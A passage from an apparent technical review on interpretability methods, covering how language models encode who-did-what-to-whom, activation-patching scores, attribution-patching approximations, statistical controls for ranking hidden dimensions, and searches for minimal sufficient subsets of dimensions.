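The researcher makes two swaps, one between the nurse and the pilot and one between the nurse and the baker. In a left-to-right model, both swaps would happen at later mentions of the nouns.

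In "The nurse thanked the pilot and the baker warned the clerk," the nurse and the baker are both agents. If the dimensions encode only whether a noun is an agent or a patient, swapping them between the nurse and the baker should change nothing, while swapping them between the nurse and the pilot should exchange their roles. Dimensions that encode only which clause a noun belongs to should have no effect when swapped between the nurse and the pilot, but swapping them between the two agents should make the baker thank the pilot and the nurse warn the clerk. To show a relation to a particular verb, the same set of dimensions must be able to exchange both roles and clauses.

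A set could also pass both tests by combining one dimension for the label with another for the clause. In that case, the pair would encode "subject of thanked", but neither dimension would encode it alone. The clause marker might also just count clauses, so that the nurse is "agent in clause one" whatever the verb. To check, the researcher can copy each noun's values from "The baker warned the clerk and the nurse thanked the pilot". The answers should change if the marker counts clauses and stay the same if it identifies the verb.

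McCoy and colleagues edited vectors for sentences of this two-clause form, with separate roles for the subject of each clause. Their edits replaced one noun with another but did not exchange roles between clauses.

### Binding and order

The clearest between-position result, in which Feng and Steinhardt made opposite shifts at two countries and the model paired each person with the other's country, fits the additive picture well. They propose that the model gives each name an index, or binding ID, and gives the same index to the country that goes with it. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country that shares her index. The vector for name e in pair k is then

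f(e) + b(k),

where f depends only on the name and b only on the pair. Adding b(1) − b(0) at the first name and subtracting it at the second exchanges the indices and leaves f(e) untouched. Binding vectors estimated on one task also worked on others, and every sufficiently large model that they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used them. One question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

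But a binding ID indicates only that two things belong together, not which of them is the agent. Binding IDs also number the pairs in the order they appear, so the shift might be changing the model's representation of that order.

Dai and colleagues followed up on that possibility. Their texts placed seven objects in seven boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the vectors of the box names in questions about the boxes' contents and looked for the directions along which those vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction followed the order in which the boxes had appeared. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", and moving it two steps made the model answer "map". Some steps repeated an answer or skipped one, because the steps were all the same size and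 each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction.

The coordinate along this direction distinguished seven boxes, so one number can carry more than a two-way label. Because the direction is a weighted mix of dimensions, though, the result does not show that any single dimension would do the same.

Order also outweighs identity in GPT-2's handling of "Mary" and "John". The four heads that Wang and colleagues patched tell the model which name to avoid. They do this in two ways, by giving the name itself and by pointing to where it first occurred. The researchers built texts in which one of these signals or both pointed to the wrong name, and copied in the heads' outputs from them. The lead of the correct name was then close to

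2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal),

where each signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. Reversing only the position signal cut the lead from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing only the name signal left a lead of 1.77.

The position signal seems to encode something like "the second name" rather than "token 4". In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda reports that it can be patched between sentence templates that put the names at different tokens. He also ran a quick probe on GPT-2 small, using strings of seven random words, each one to three tokens long. Among tokens at the same absolute position, the probe usually identified which word in the string a token belonged to, though it did much worse on later words. Nanda warns that he did not balance word number against token position or test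 whether the model uses what the probe found.

In their box texts, Tang and colleagues separated order from identity by making the two predict different answers. They took a vector at the last token from a text with new objects in a shuffled order and copied it into the original run. If the vector carried the object itself, the model should have named one of the new objects. With vectors from the middle layers, it instead named an object from the original text, the one whose place in the order matched the copied signal. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a design closer to a two-token swap. It finds one subspace for order and another for the words themselves, then edits either or both in the keys at two boxes. Keys are the vectors that attention searches to determine which tokens to read from.

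A much simpler network cleanly separated an item's identity from its place in a relation. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained one attention layer to report the largest number so far in a sequence. "Order" in the title means size, not order of mention. One direction in the embeddings tracked size, and the rest of the vector determined which number the model printed. The researchers then replaced each part in turn with the same part of a larger number's vector. Replacing the size part transferred the larger number's standing in comparisons at 40% of the positions tested, and its identity at under 1%. Replacing the rest transferred identity at 92% and standing at under 3%. An ordinary probe predicted the number's value very accurately (R² = 0.981), yet its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with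 the size direction.

Order of mention is therefore the most serious alternative explanation. Models use it to track which things go together, and in a simple active sentence the noun mentioned first is also the subject and the agent.

### When roles multiply words

Role-filler accounts describe roles more directly, but they also suggest that a dimension swap may be the wrong tool. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, treat a sentence's vector as a sum over words, each combined with its role by a tensor product. This operation, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. For "The nurse thanked the pilot", the formula is

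h = W vec(f_nurse ⊗ r_subject + f_thanked ⊗ r_verb + f_pilot ⊗ r_object) + b,

where f stands for a word's vector and r for a role's, vec lays the grid of products out as a list, and W and b are fitted to the model. With sentences of this simple shape, the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors that three language models held at the full stop.

To exchange the two roles, one has to add

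W vec((f_pilot − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_subject − r_object)).

This edit depends on the words as well as the roles, so a new pair of nouns needs a new edit. Swapping dimensions between tokens has the same problem. Suppose "nurse" is the number 2, "pilot" is 5, the subject role is the vector (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying each word by its role gives (2, 0) for the nurse as subject and (0, 5) for the pilot as object. Exchanging the roles should give (0, 2) and (5, 0), but swapping the first dimension gives (0, 0) and (2, 5), which leaves the first token with no word and the second with two. The swap fails because the role determines which dimension holds the word. A dimension swap can exchange roles if the model adds them to words, as in a binding ID, and if the addition changes only a few dimensions.

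McCoy and colleagues applied this kind of formula to every token that varied between prompts in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, they subtracted the predicted vector for "polite" in its old role and added the one for its new role. The edit changes every number in the vector. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, the rate was 98.0% for moving an adjective, 95.8% for a relative clause and 89.2% for a prepositional phrase.

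They also tested whether these edits only changed word positions. Consider two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but between different grammatical roles. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. The results for relative clauses were less clear, with the wrong edit working up to 61% of the time. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a model uses grammatical roles, not just word order.

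Role edits became much less successful when the researchers edited only the word they wanted to move, and not the later tokens that also carry traces of it. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well. A role seems to be spread over more of the sentence than a word is, so swapping only at two nouns could easily leave most of the role in place. The success of the wider edits is therefore not evidence that a two-noun swap would work.

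### Weak traces of who did what to whom

Other studies have had trouble finding agent and patient in hidden vectors at all. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each one with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. If a model's vectors reflect meaning, the original's vector should be more similar to the passive's than to the reversed sentence's. They tested BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, mostly using the vector at a single token that can reflect the whole sentence, such as the full stop.

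In all four models, similarity between sentences reflected their grammatical form, not who did what to whom, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect these roles. Overall similarity could miss a role that occupies only a few dimensions, but Denning and colleagues also looked at subsets of the hidden units and found little evidence of roles there. This finding counts more directly against the idea that a handful of dimensions carries them.

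This is compatible with what McCoy and colleagues found at the full stop, although the two results seem to conflict. They trained a decoder to rebuild simple sentences from that one vector. It did so perfectly for all seven models they tested, so it could tell "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain". But those sentences were all active, so word order was enough to identify the agent. With more varied sentences, a formula based on word positions fitted the full stop's vector better than one based on syntactic roles. The vector can therefore contain enough information to identify the agent without having any dimension that marks agents in both active and passive sentences.

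An attempt to edit roles across such constructions also gave a negative result. Dawlah and colleagues studied a small part of the residual stream that researchers can read out as words. They used active, passive, cleft and other sentences in which the agent came either before or after the patient, and fitted a direction for the agent role. Pushing a model along this direction changed which noun it reported as the agent, but by their score it changed the binding no more than equally strong control pushes, which included pushes along random directions and directions for people who weren't in the sentence. An edit can therefore change the model's answer to "who did it?" without changing the role the model has assigned.

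Denning and colleagues found some attention heads that captured who did what to whom in both active and passive sentences. If a model encodes a relation mainly in which tokens attend to which, a dimension swap could miss it even though the model represents it correctly.

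## Measuring and ranking the effect of each dimension

If a few dimensions carry a relation, the direct way to find them is to swap each dimension between tokens, measure how much the output changes, and rank the dimensions by that change. Some dimension will always rank first, even if none carries the relation. Using a different output score or ranking rule can also change which dimension ranks first.

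### Output scores

Let a be the model's correct answer before the edit and b the rival answer. Common scores are the probability ratio p(b)/p(a), the logit difference between a and b, and the share of sentences in which the answer flips from a to b. For a single sentence, the first two are equivalent because the logit difference is the logarithm of p(a)/p(b), but their averages over many sentences can rank dimensions differently.

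Suppose that a leads by 1.5 logits in each of ten sentences. Swapping dimension A cuts the lead by 2 in one sentence and does nothing in the other nine. Swapping dimension B cuts it by 0.3 in all ten.

| Score, averaged over ten sentences | Dimension A | Dimension B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Relative rise in probability ratio | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Share of answers flipped | 10% | 0% |

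Dimension B ranks first by logit difference, and dimension A ranks first by the other two measures. The ratio grows exponentially with the change in logits, so one large effect can outweigh many small ones. A dimension that encodes a role should have an effect in most sentences, so the logit difference suits this purpose better.

The share of flipped answers is too coarse to measure the effect of most single dimensions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses sentences like the "Mary" and "John" ones, where the right name's logit is on average about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, making the right name about 33 times as likely. An edit that reduces this difference by one logit has a substantial effect but will flip few answers. The paper's preferred measure is therefore the fraction of the logit difference that an edit removes.

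Another possible score is the probability of the right answer alone, but using it can change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patches MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, on factual-recall prompts. Its ratio for how strongly the subject's last token stands out is 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a poorly chosen score does the most harm in exploratory work, such as ranking. It recommends computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. However, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the logit difference depends on the choice of rival answer, which may be arbitrary if several continuations are plausible.

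A raw change in logits is also hard to compare across sentences and models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divide it by the change that a different input would cause:

(s_base − s_edited) / (s_base − s_source).

Each s is an average over sentence pairs. It is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if the edit has as much effect as changing the subject's number in the text. For a role swap, the source would be the mirrored sentence, with the same two answers in the same order.

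### Single-neuron effects on verb agreement

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* measures the effect of one neuron at a time with a quantity called the natural indirect effect. Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. For the prompt "The athlete", the steps are:

1. Run the model on "The athlete" and compute y, here p("confuse")/p("confuses").
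2. Run it on "The athletes" and record the value of one neuron.
3. Run it on "The athlete" again with that neuron set to the recorded value, and compute the new ratio, y′.
4. Average y′/y − 1 over many prompts and verbs.

If y rises from 0.010 to 0.015, the effect for that prompt is 0.5. The text stays the same, so any change comes through the one neuron. Changing the word itself gives the total effect, which was between about 1,000 and 5,000 in GPT-2 when the verb came straight after the subject. Because the measure uses a ratio, it has no upper limit for neurons that push towards the wrong form but cannot fall below −1 for those that push towards the right form.

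The study uses six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each. In two, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses" and "The friend that the lawyers like". The others separate subject and verb with one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("The mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love confuses"). The researchers generated the prompts from templates so the model could not rely on word combinations common in its training data. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 layers with 768 neurons each to 48 layers with 1,600 each. These neuron counts match the length of the hidden vector, so the neurons are the dimensions of that vector, not the more numerous MLP neurons.

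For each layer, the study reports the average effect of the top 5% of neurons. When subject and verb were adjacent, this average kept rising towards the last layer. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, it peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the last layer. The peaks were also lower. Larger models had smaller maximum effects, spread over more layers.

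The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the verb immediately follows the subject. But if they edited each neuron at the subject's token, a single mechanism could explain both patterns. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so the model predicts the next word directly from the vector there, and even a last-layer edit can change the verb. Once another word follows the subject, a last-layer edit at the subject can't affect the prediction, because no attention layer remains to carry it forward. A ranking of dimensions should therefore compare effects within one layer and position before comparing them across layers.

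Picking the top 5% of dimensions and averaging their effects would give a positive number even if all the effects were noise. As a good check on this, the study ran the same procedure on copies of GPT-2 with random weights, which gave a tiny peak at the first layer and values close to zero above it.

### Ranking without editing the model

A researcher can also rank dimensions from the hidden vectors alone. Antverg and Belinkov compared three such rules on multilingual BERT.

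The first ranking method uses the weights of a linear probe trained to predict the property from all 768 dimensions. It sorts the dimensions by the average size of their weights. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that this ranking is fragile, since the weights depend on correlations between dimensions, on their variance and on how the training penalises large weights. If two dimensions always have the same value, a probe predicts equally well with a weight of 1 on each or a weight of 2 on one and 0 on the other, so the ranking of those two dimensions depends on arbitrary details of training.

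The second is the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, which picks dimensions one at a time. Once it has chosen one of two identical dimensions, the other adds no new information and drops down the list, even if the model uses both. This treats duplicates consistently, but perhaps not in the right way for this purpose. Antverg and Belinkov add that the search may miss informative dimensions whose values are not normally distributed.

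The third rule needs no probe. For each dimension d, it adds up the gaps between the class means:

r(d) = Σ |q(z, d) − q(z′, d)|,

where q(z, d) is the mean of dimension d over words with value z, and the sum covers all pairs of values. For singular and plural, r(d) is simply the distance between the two means. This is by far the cheapest of the three, since it takes only averaging and sorting.

All three rules could put a dimension first that the model never reads.

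### The best ranking depends on the purpose

In the first of two tests of the rankings, Antverg and Belinkov gave probes only the top-ranked dimensions and measured accuracy. They did this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer, testing each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. Earlier work had scored each ranking only with the probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

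Confusing the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking mattered in about half of the combinations. In some, the Gaussian probe with a random or even reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own ranking once it had enough dimensions. In others, where the Gaussian probe fitted the data badly, the linear probe won with a random or reversed ranking. A good probe can therefore make a bad ranking look better than a good one. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate but less selective, which suggests that it memorised more. With small sets of dimensions, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

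In the second test, they shifted the top dimensions of each ranking, as in their comparison with zeroing. The table shows results for layer 12 at the point where editing more dimensions stopped raising the share of predictions in which only the property changed. It gives that share and the number of dimensions edited by then.

| Property | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
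| English tense | 51%, 60 dimensions | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |

Ranking by class means usually did worse than the other two in the probing test, but here it needed the fewest dimensions for all three properties. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for probing with small sets, had the lowest share in every row. So the dimensions from which a probe can most easily read a property are not necessarily the ones where an edit can change it.

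However, the comparison favours the class-mean ranking, because the edit shifts each dimension in proportion to the difference between its class means. The dimensions that the edit changes most therefore come first in that ranking. Its lead also shrank in XLM-R, another multilingual model. For English tense at layer 7, the probe-weight ranking reached 34% and the class-mean ranking only 9%.

### Estimating effects from gradients

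Measuring each dimension's effect directly avoids the problem of unread dimensions, but it takes one run of the model per dimension and sentence. With 4,096 dimensions in each of 32 layers and 300 sentences, that is about 39 million runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion MLP neurons to test on a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

Attribution patching approximates these effects faster. The gradient of the score with respect to a dimension is the rate at which the score would change if that dimension changed slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the change in value that a swap makes gives an estimate of the swap's effect. For swaps between two inputs, two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every dimension at every layer.

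A swap changes the same dimension at two positions, i and j, so its estimate has two parts, which combine to

s′ − s ≈ (h(j,d) − h(i,d)) × (g(i,d) − g(j,d)).

Both values come from the same run, so one forward pass is enough. In the four-dimensional example with the nurse and the pilot, the score was twice the difference in dimension 3, so the gradients in that dimension are 2 at "nurse" and −2 at "pilot". The estimate is (−1.5 − 1.5) × (2 − (−2)) = −12, which equals the measured effect. The nouns also differ by 3.0 in dimension 1, but the gradients there are zero, so the estimate is zero. The estimate is exact here only because the toy model is linear.

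Real models are not linear, and Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the method misses important components. One is saturation. The function that produces attention weights flattens out at both ends, where its gradient is close to zero. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and the first leads by 6 in attention score, so its weight is 0.998. An edit that lowers its score by 8 cuts the weight by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a cut of only 0.02. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the opposite case, in which a small attention weight α grows large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

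The other failure is cancellation. A dimension may raise the score directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates this reduction by 10%, the estimated effect drops to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. For saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for what follows.

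Saturation is a particular concern for relations. If a model pairs names with countries by matching a shared index, as Feng and Steinhardt proposed, then a dimension that holds the index works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

Studies disagree on how accurate the estimates are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds that, for connections between components, the estimates correlate only weakly with measured effects (R² = 0.27) and are about twice as large. Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests 14 pairings of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. Over all attention heads, the rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) was between 0.35 and 0.72. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by measured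 effect but 27th by gradient.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's response further on, not to the component itself, so looking at a dimension cannot reveal whether its estimate is sound. They correct the estimate with a second-order term,

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in value and H describes how the gradient itself changes. This usually helps, but in one case with large changes it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five steps brought it down to 18%. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component. A real swap takes one forward pass, so for a single dimension it is simpler to measure the effect.

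*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes a correction that takes less computation. Most of the error comes from a few components, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task, so the method measures those few components exactly and uses the results to adjust the rest. Taking the gradient halfway between the old and new values also helps. For edits to the whole vector, *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that estimates from halfway gradients come close to the measured effect. When the data contain every pair in both directions, the usual estimate's error is about twice as large as the halfway estimate's and has the opposite sign.

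Another variant, RelP, computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model in which each nonlinear part keeps the setting it had on the actual input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares RelP with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two values. The study ranked components of Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement using 300 sentence pairs and tested the rankings on 40 others. RelP did better in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. *RelP* (2025) also reports an improvement over integrated gradients for neuron circuits.

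RelP holds the attention weights fixed during the backward pass, so it gives a score of zero to any dimension that acts only by changing those weights. Agreement tests may not reveal this problem. A binding index could be such a dimension, so for relational properties it is safer to use ordinary gradients with the attention correction, or to measure the effect directly.

Any of these approximations works best as a filter for choosing which neurons to test. Yao and colleagues treat RelP scores as hypotheses and then test the top neurons by editing them. Scoring all 131,072 MLP neurons of Pythia-1B at one token position took them about 40 seconds. Editing a set of neurons and re-running the test sentences took one to two seconds, so testing every neuron individually would take about 1.5 to 3 days. Testing only the top neurons removes those whose scores were too high, but it cannot recover those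 whose scores were too low for them to be tested.

### Ruling out chance

A dimension's effect varies from sentence to sentence, so a ranking needs an average over many. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute size of each effect so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. That suits a search for any dimension that affects the output. A signed average is better for a claim about roles, because a dimension that pushes towards the exchanged answer in half the sentences and away from it in the rest does not encode the role consistently. Absolute values also average above zero even when the effects are pure noise.

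Researchers must rank the dimensions on one set of sentences and test them on another. Suppose none of 4,096 dimensions has a real effect, the effect measured on a single sentence varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the researcher averages over 100 sentences. Each average then has a standard error of 0.05 logits. The largest of the 4,096 averages will typically be about 0.18 logits, which looks like a clear result, but the same dimension will average about zero on new sentences.

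Yao and colleagues ranked neurons on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 192 others. Both sets used the same 16 subject nouns, so the researchers also ran a test with 13 new ones. New nouns matter even more for a role swap, because a dimension that separates "nurse" from "pilot" without encoding role could still pass the test on any number of new sentences about nurses and pilots.

Significance tests need a correction for the number of dimensions tested. At the usual 5% threshold, about 205 of 4,096 dimensions with no effect would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000012, and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can discard real but small effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most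 0.05 × k/4,096, and accepts the first k dimensions. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted dimensions should be false positives. If the researcher first uses separate sentences to pick a shortlist of 50 dimensions, the correction needs to cover only those 50.

Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to check whether a ranking has left out important components. They edit random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a one-sided Welch's t-test to put an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, which fails when dimensions interact.

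Agreement between rankings is another useful check if the researcher knows how much to expect by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculate that two random lists of 100 dimensions out of 768 share 13 on average, and that three lists have 1.7 in common. A researcher could rank the dimensions separately on two halves of the sentences and compare the overlap between the two top-100 lists with the 13 expected by chance.

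Editing random dimensions controls for the effect of the edit itself. In a swap, the random dimensions should differ between the two nouns about as much as the top-ranked ones do, because a control that swaps nearly equal values would make any ranking look good. Editing dimensions in reverse order of rank is a stricter control. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted dimensions towards the opposite value, starting from the bottom of the ranking had no effect on the output, as it should. But when they set dimensions to zero, starting from the bottom sometimes worked better than starting from the top.

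## Combining ranked dimensions into a minimal subset

A ranking scores dimensions one at a time, but a model may store a role across several of them. To find such a group, a researcher swaps several dimensions at once and looks for a small set whose swap still exchanges the roles. Reversing the answer by swapping 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions would show little about where the model stores the role.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal subsets

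A subset of dimensions is sufficient if swapping all its members at once produces at least a chosen fraction of a reference effect. For roles, a good reference is the effect of giving each noun its whole vector from the mirrored sentence, with movement towards the exchanged answer counted as positive. If the reference effect is 10 logits and the researcher sets the threshold at 80%, a sufficient subset must have an effect of at least 8 logits. A dimension is necessary if every sufficient subset contains it.

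*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four meanings of "minimal" for circuits, which are sets of components that together reproduce a network's behaviour. The paper's toy network has six components, each computing 0 or 1 from two inputs, x1 and x2. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Component v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 are both 1 when the inputs differ, and v6 is always 0. Because v2 and v3 cancel out, as do v4 and v5, the network always outputs x2.

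| Term | Requirement, besides being sufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is needed | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Dropping any single member breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Dropping any group of members breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient subset is smaller | v1 |

In the second row, dropping v2 alone leaves an unmatched copy of x1, which spoils the output, and so does dropping v3 alone. Surprisingly, dropping both works, because the remaining dimension, v1, is enough. A subset is usually called minimal if a researcher cannot drop any single dimension from it, but such a subset is only locally minimal.

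If the effects of dimensions simply add up, a locally minimal subset is also subset-minimal, because every member must have a positive effect. It can still be much larger than the smallest subset that reaches the threshold. Suppose two dimensions have an effect of 4 logits each, eight others have an effect of 1 each, and the threshold is 8. The eight weak dimensions form a minimal subset, since dropping any one of them leaves 7, but the two strong dimensions also reach the threshold by themselves.

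The only general way to be sure of finding the smallest subset is to test every subset in order of size. With 4,096 dimensions, there are 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion triples and 12 trillion sets of four. At one second per test, the pairs would take 97 days and the triples 363 years. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons in an arbitrary circuit is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems, so researchers usually look for a subset that is minimal but perhaps not the smallest.

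### A role stored by majority vote

The effects of swapping single dimensions can be a poor guide to choosing a subset, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a model reads a noun's role from three dimensions, A, B and C, which are each 1 at the agent and 0 at the patient. Its later layers treat the noun with more 1s as the agent. The table shows the results of swaps between the two nouns in "The nurse thanked the pilot".

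| Dimensions swapped | Values at "nurse" | Values at "pilot" | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | nurse |
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | nurse |
| A and B | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | pilot |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | pilot |

Swapping any two of the three dimensions A, B and C reverses the roles, but swapping only one changes nothing. Ranking dimensions by their individual effects would therefore give all three a score of zero, the same as the thousands of dimensions unrelated to roles. Leaving out one dimension at a time also fails, because swapping the other two still reverses the roles, which makes each dimension seem dispensable. Each is missing from one of the three minimal subsets (A and B, A and C, B and C), so no dimension is necessary.

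A real model probably wouldn't follow such a clean voting rule, and swapping one dimension might still lower the logit difference a little. But components' effects can depend on each other. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) studied which components of GPT-2 lead it to prefer "she" after "The nurse said that", and found that some amplify each other's effects while others work more or less independently.

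A simple measure of this is the effect of swapping two dimensions together minus the sum of their separate effects. For A and B, it equals the whole reversal. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *ApproxBrain*, deleting neurons from simulated fly nervous systems and recording how much of a behaviour is lost. They tried 24 random pairs in a simulated walking circuit, and every one had an interaction of exactly zero, so testing random pairs is an inefficient way to look for interactions. The one strong interaction in that circuit was negative, the opposite of what a majority vote produces, because losing either neuron was enough to stop the walking.

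A more efficient test measures each dimension's effect when a random half of the others are already swapped. In the majority vote, swapping A as well reverses the roles whenever exactly one of B and C is already swapped, which happens half the time. So A has an average effect of half a reversal, although swapping it alone has no effect. Kramár and colleagues use a similar random-subset check to look for missed components.

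### Searching for a subset

The simplest search follows the ranking. The researcher swaps the top dimension, then the top two, then the top three, and stops when the effect reaches the threshold or levels off. A binary search over the length of the list is faster. It starts with the top 2,048 dimensions, halves or extends the list depending on the result, and after about 12 tests finds a number k for which the top k dimensions are sufficient and the top k − 1 are not. As Hadad and colleagues point out, such a search guarantees only a quasi-minimal result, in which the last dimension is needed but many of those ranked above it may not be.

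Greedy addition builds the subset one dimension at a time, like the greedy search for probes, but chooses each dimension by the effect of the joint swap. Choosing ten dimensions out of 4,096 takes about 41,000 tests. With the majority vote, however, all dimensions tie in the first round. A search that broke ties at random would add about 1,000 irrelevant dimensions, on average, before it picked A, B or C, and it could identify a partner only in the round after that.

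Backward removal starts with every dimension swapped, then tries leaving out each one in turn. If the effect stays above the threshold, that dimension stays out. In the majority-vote example, this correctly removes whichever of A, B and C is tested first and keeps the other two. One pass takes 4,096 tests. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass gives a subset-minimal result if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding members never makes a sufficient subset insufficient. Otherwise, the researcher has to repeat the passes until no remaining dimension can be removed on its own without the effect falling below the threshold. This can take up to about 8.4 million tests and guarantees only local minimality.

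Dimension swaps can violate monotonicity, because adding a dimension with a negative effect may bring a sufficient subset back below the threshold. Swapping every dimension between two nouns also leaves the answer unchanged, so backward removal would start from an insufficient set. Taking each noun's new values from the mirrored sentence avoids this, as does starting from a sufficient list of top-ranked dimensions.

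Testing dimensions in groups can avoid most of the tests. Mahdavi and colleagues remove a large group and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, they discard the whole group, and if not, they split the group and test the parts. When only k of n candidates are needed and sufficiency is monotonic, this takes on the order of k × log n tests instead of n. On the walking circuit, the method reached 148 neurons, the size of the best published circuit, in five of seven runs, using 66 to 97 tests. Their more general search method stopped at 221 neurons.

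None of these searches can rule out a smaller sufficient subset. To do that, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, groups of dimensions that every sufficient subset must draw at least one member from. In the majority vote, A and B form a blocking set because C alone cannot reverse the roles. The other two pairs are blocking sets for the same reason. No single dimension belongs to all three pairs, so a sufficient subset needs at least two.

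If sufficiency is monotonic, finding more blocking sets raises this lower bound until it equals the size of the smallest sufficient subset. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three components in small image classifiers. Testing all triples of 4,096 dimensions is impractical, but a shortlist of 50 has only 19,600 triples, which would take about five and a half hours to test at one second each.

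### Training an on-off mask

Instead of trying subsets one after another, a researcher can train a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each dimension to edit and a 0 for each dimension to leave alone. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. Theirs had two layers of 650 hidden units. They replaced the hidden vector h at the subject with

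ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b,

where m is the mask, b is a list of replacement values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts both m and b. It lowers the probability of the verb form that the model originally preferred, relative to the other form, while a penalty limits the number of 1s in the mask.

Gradient descent can't train a mask entry that jumps between 0 and 1, so De Cao and colleagues trained a distribution for each entry instead. During training, they sampled each entry from its distribution, which often gives exactly 0 and otherwise gives a number up to 1. Afterwards, they set entries with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

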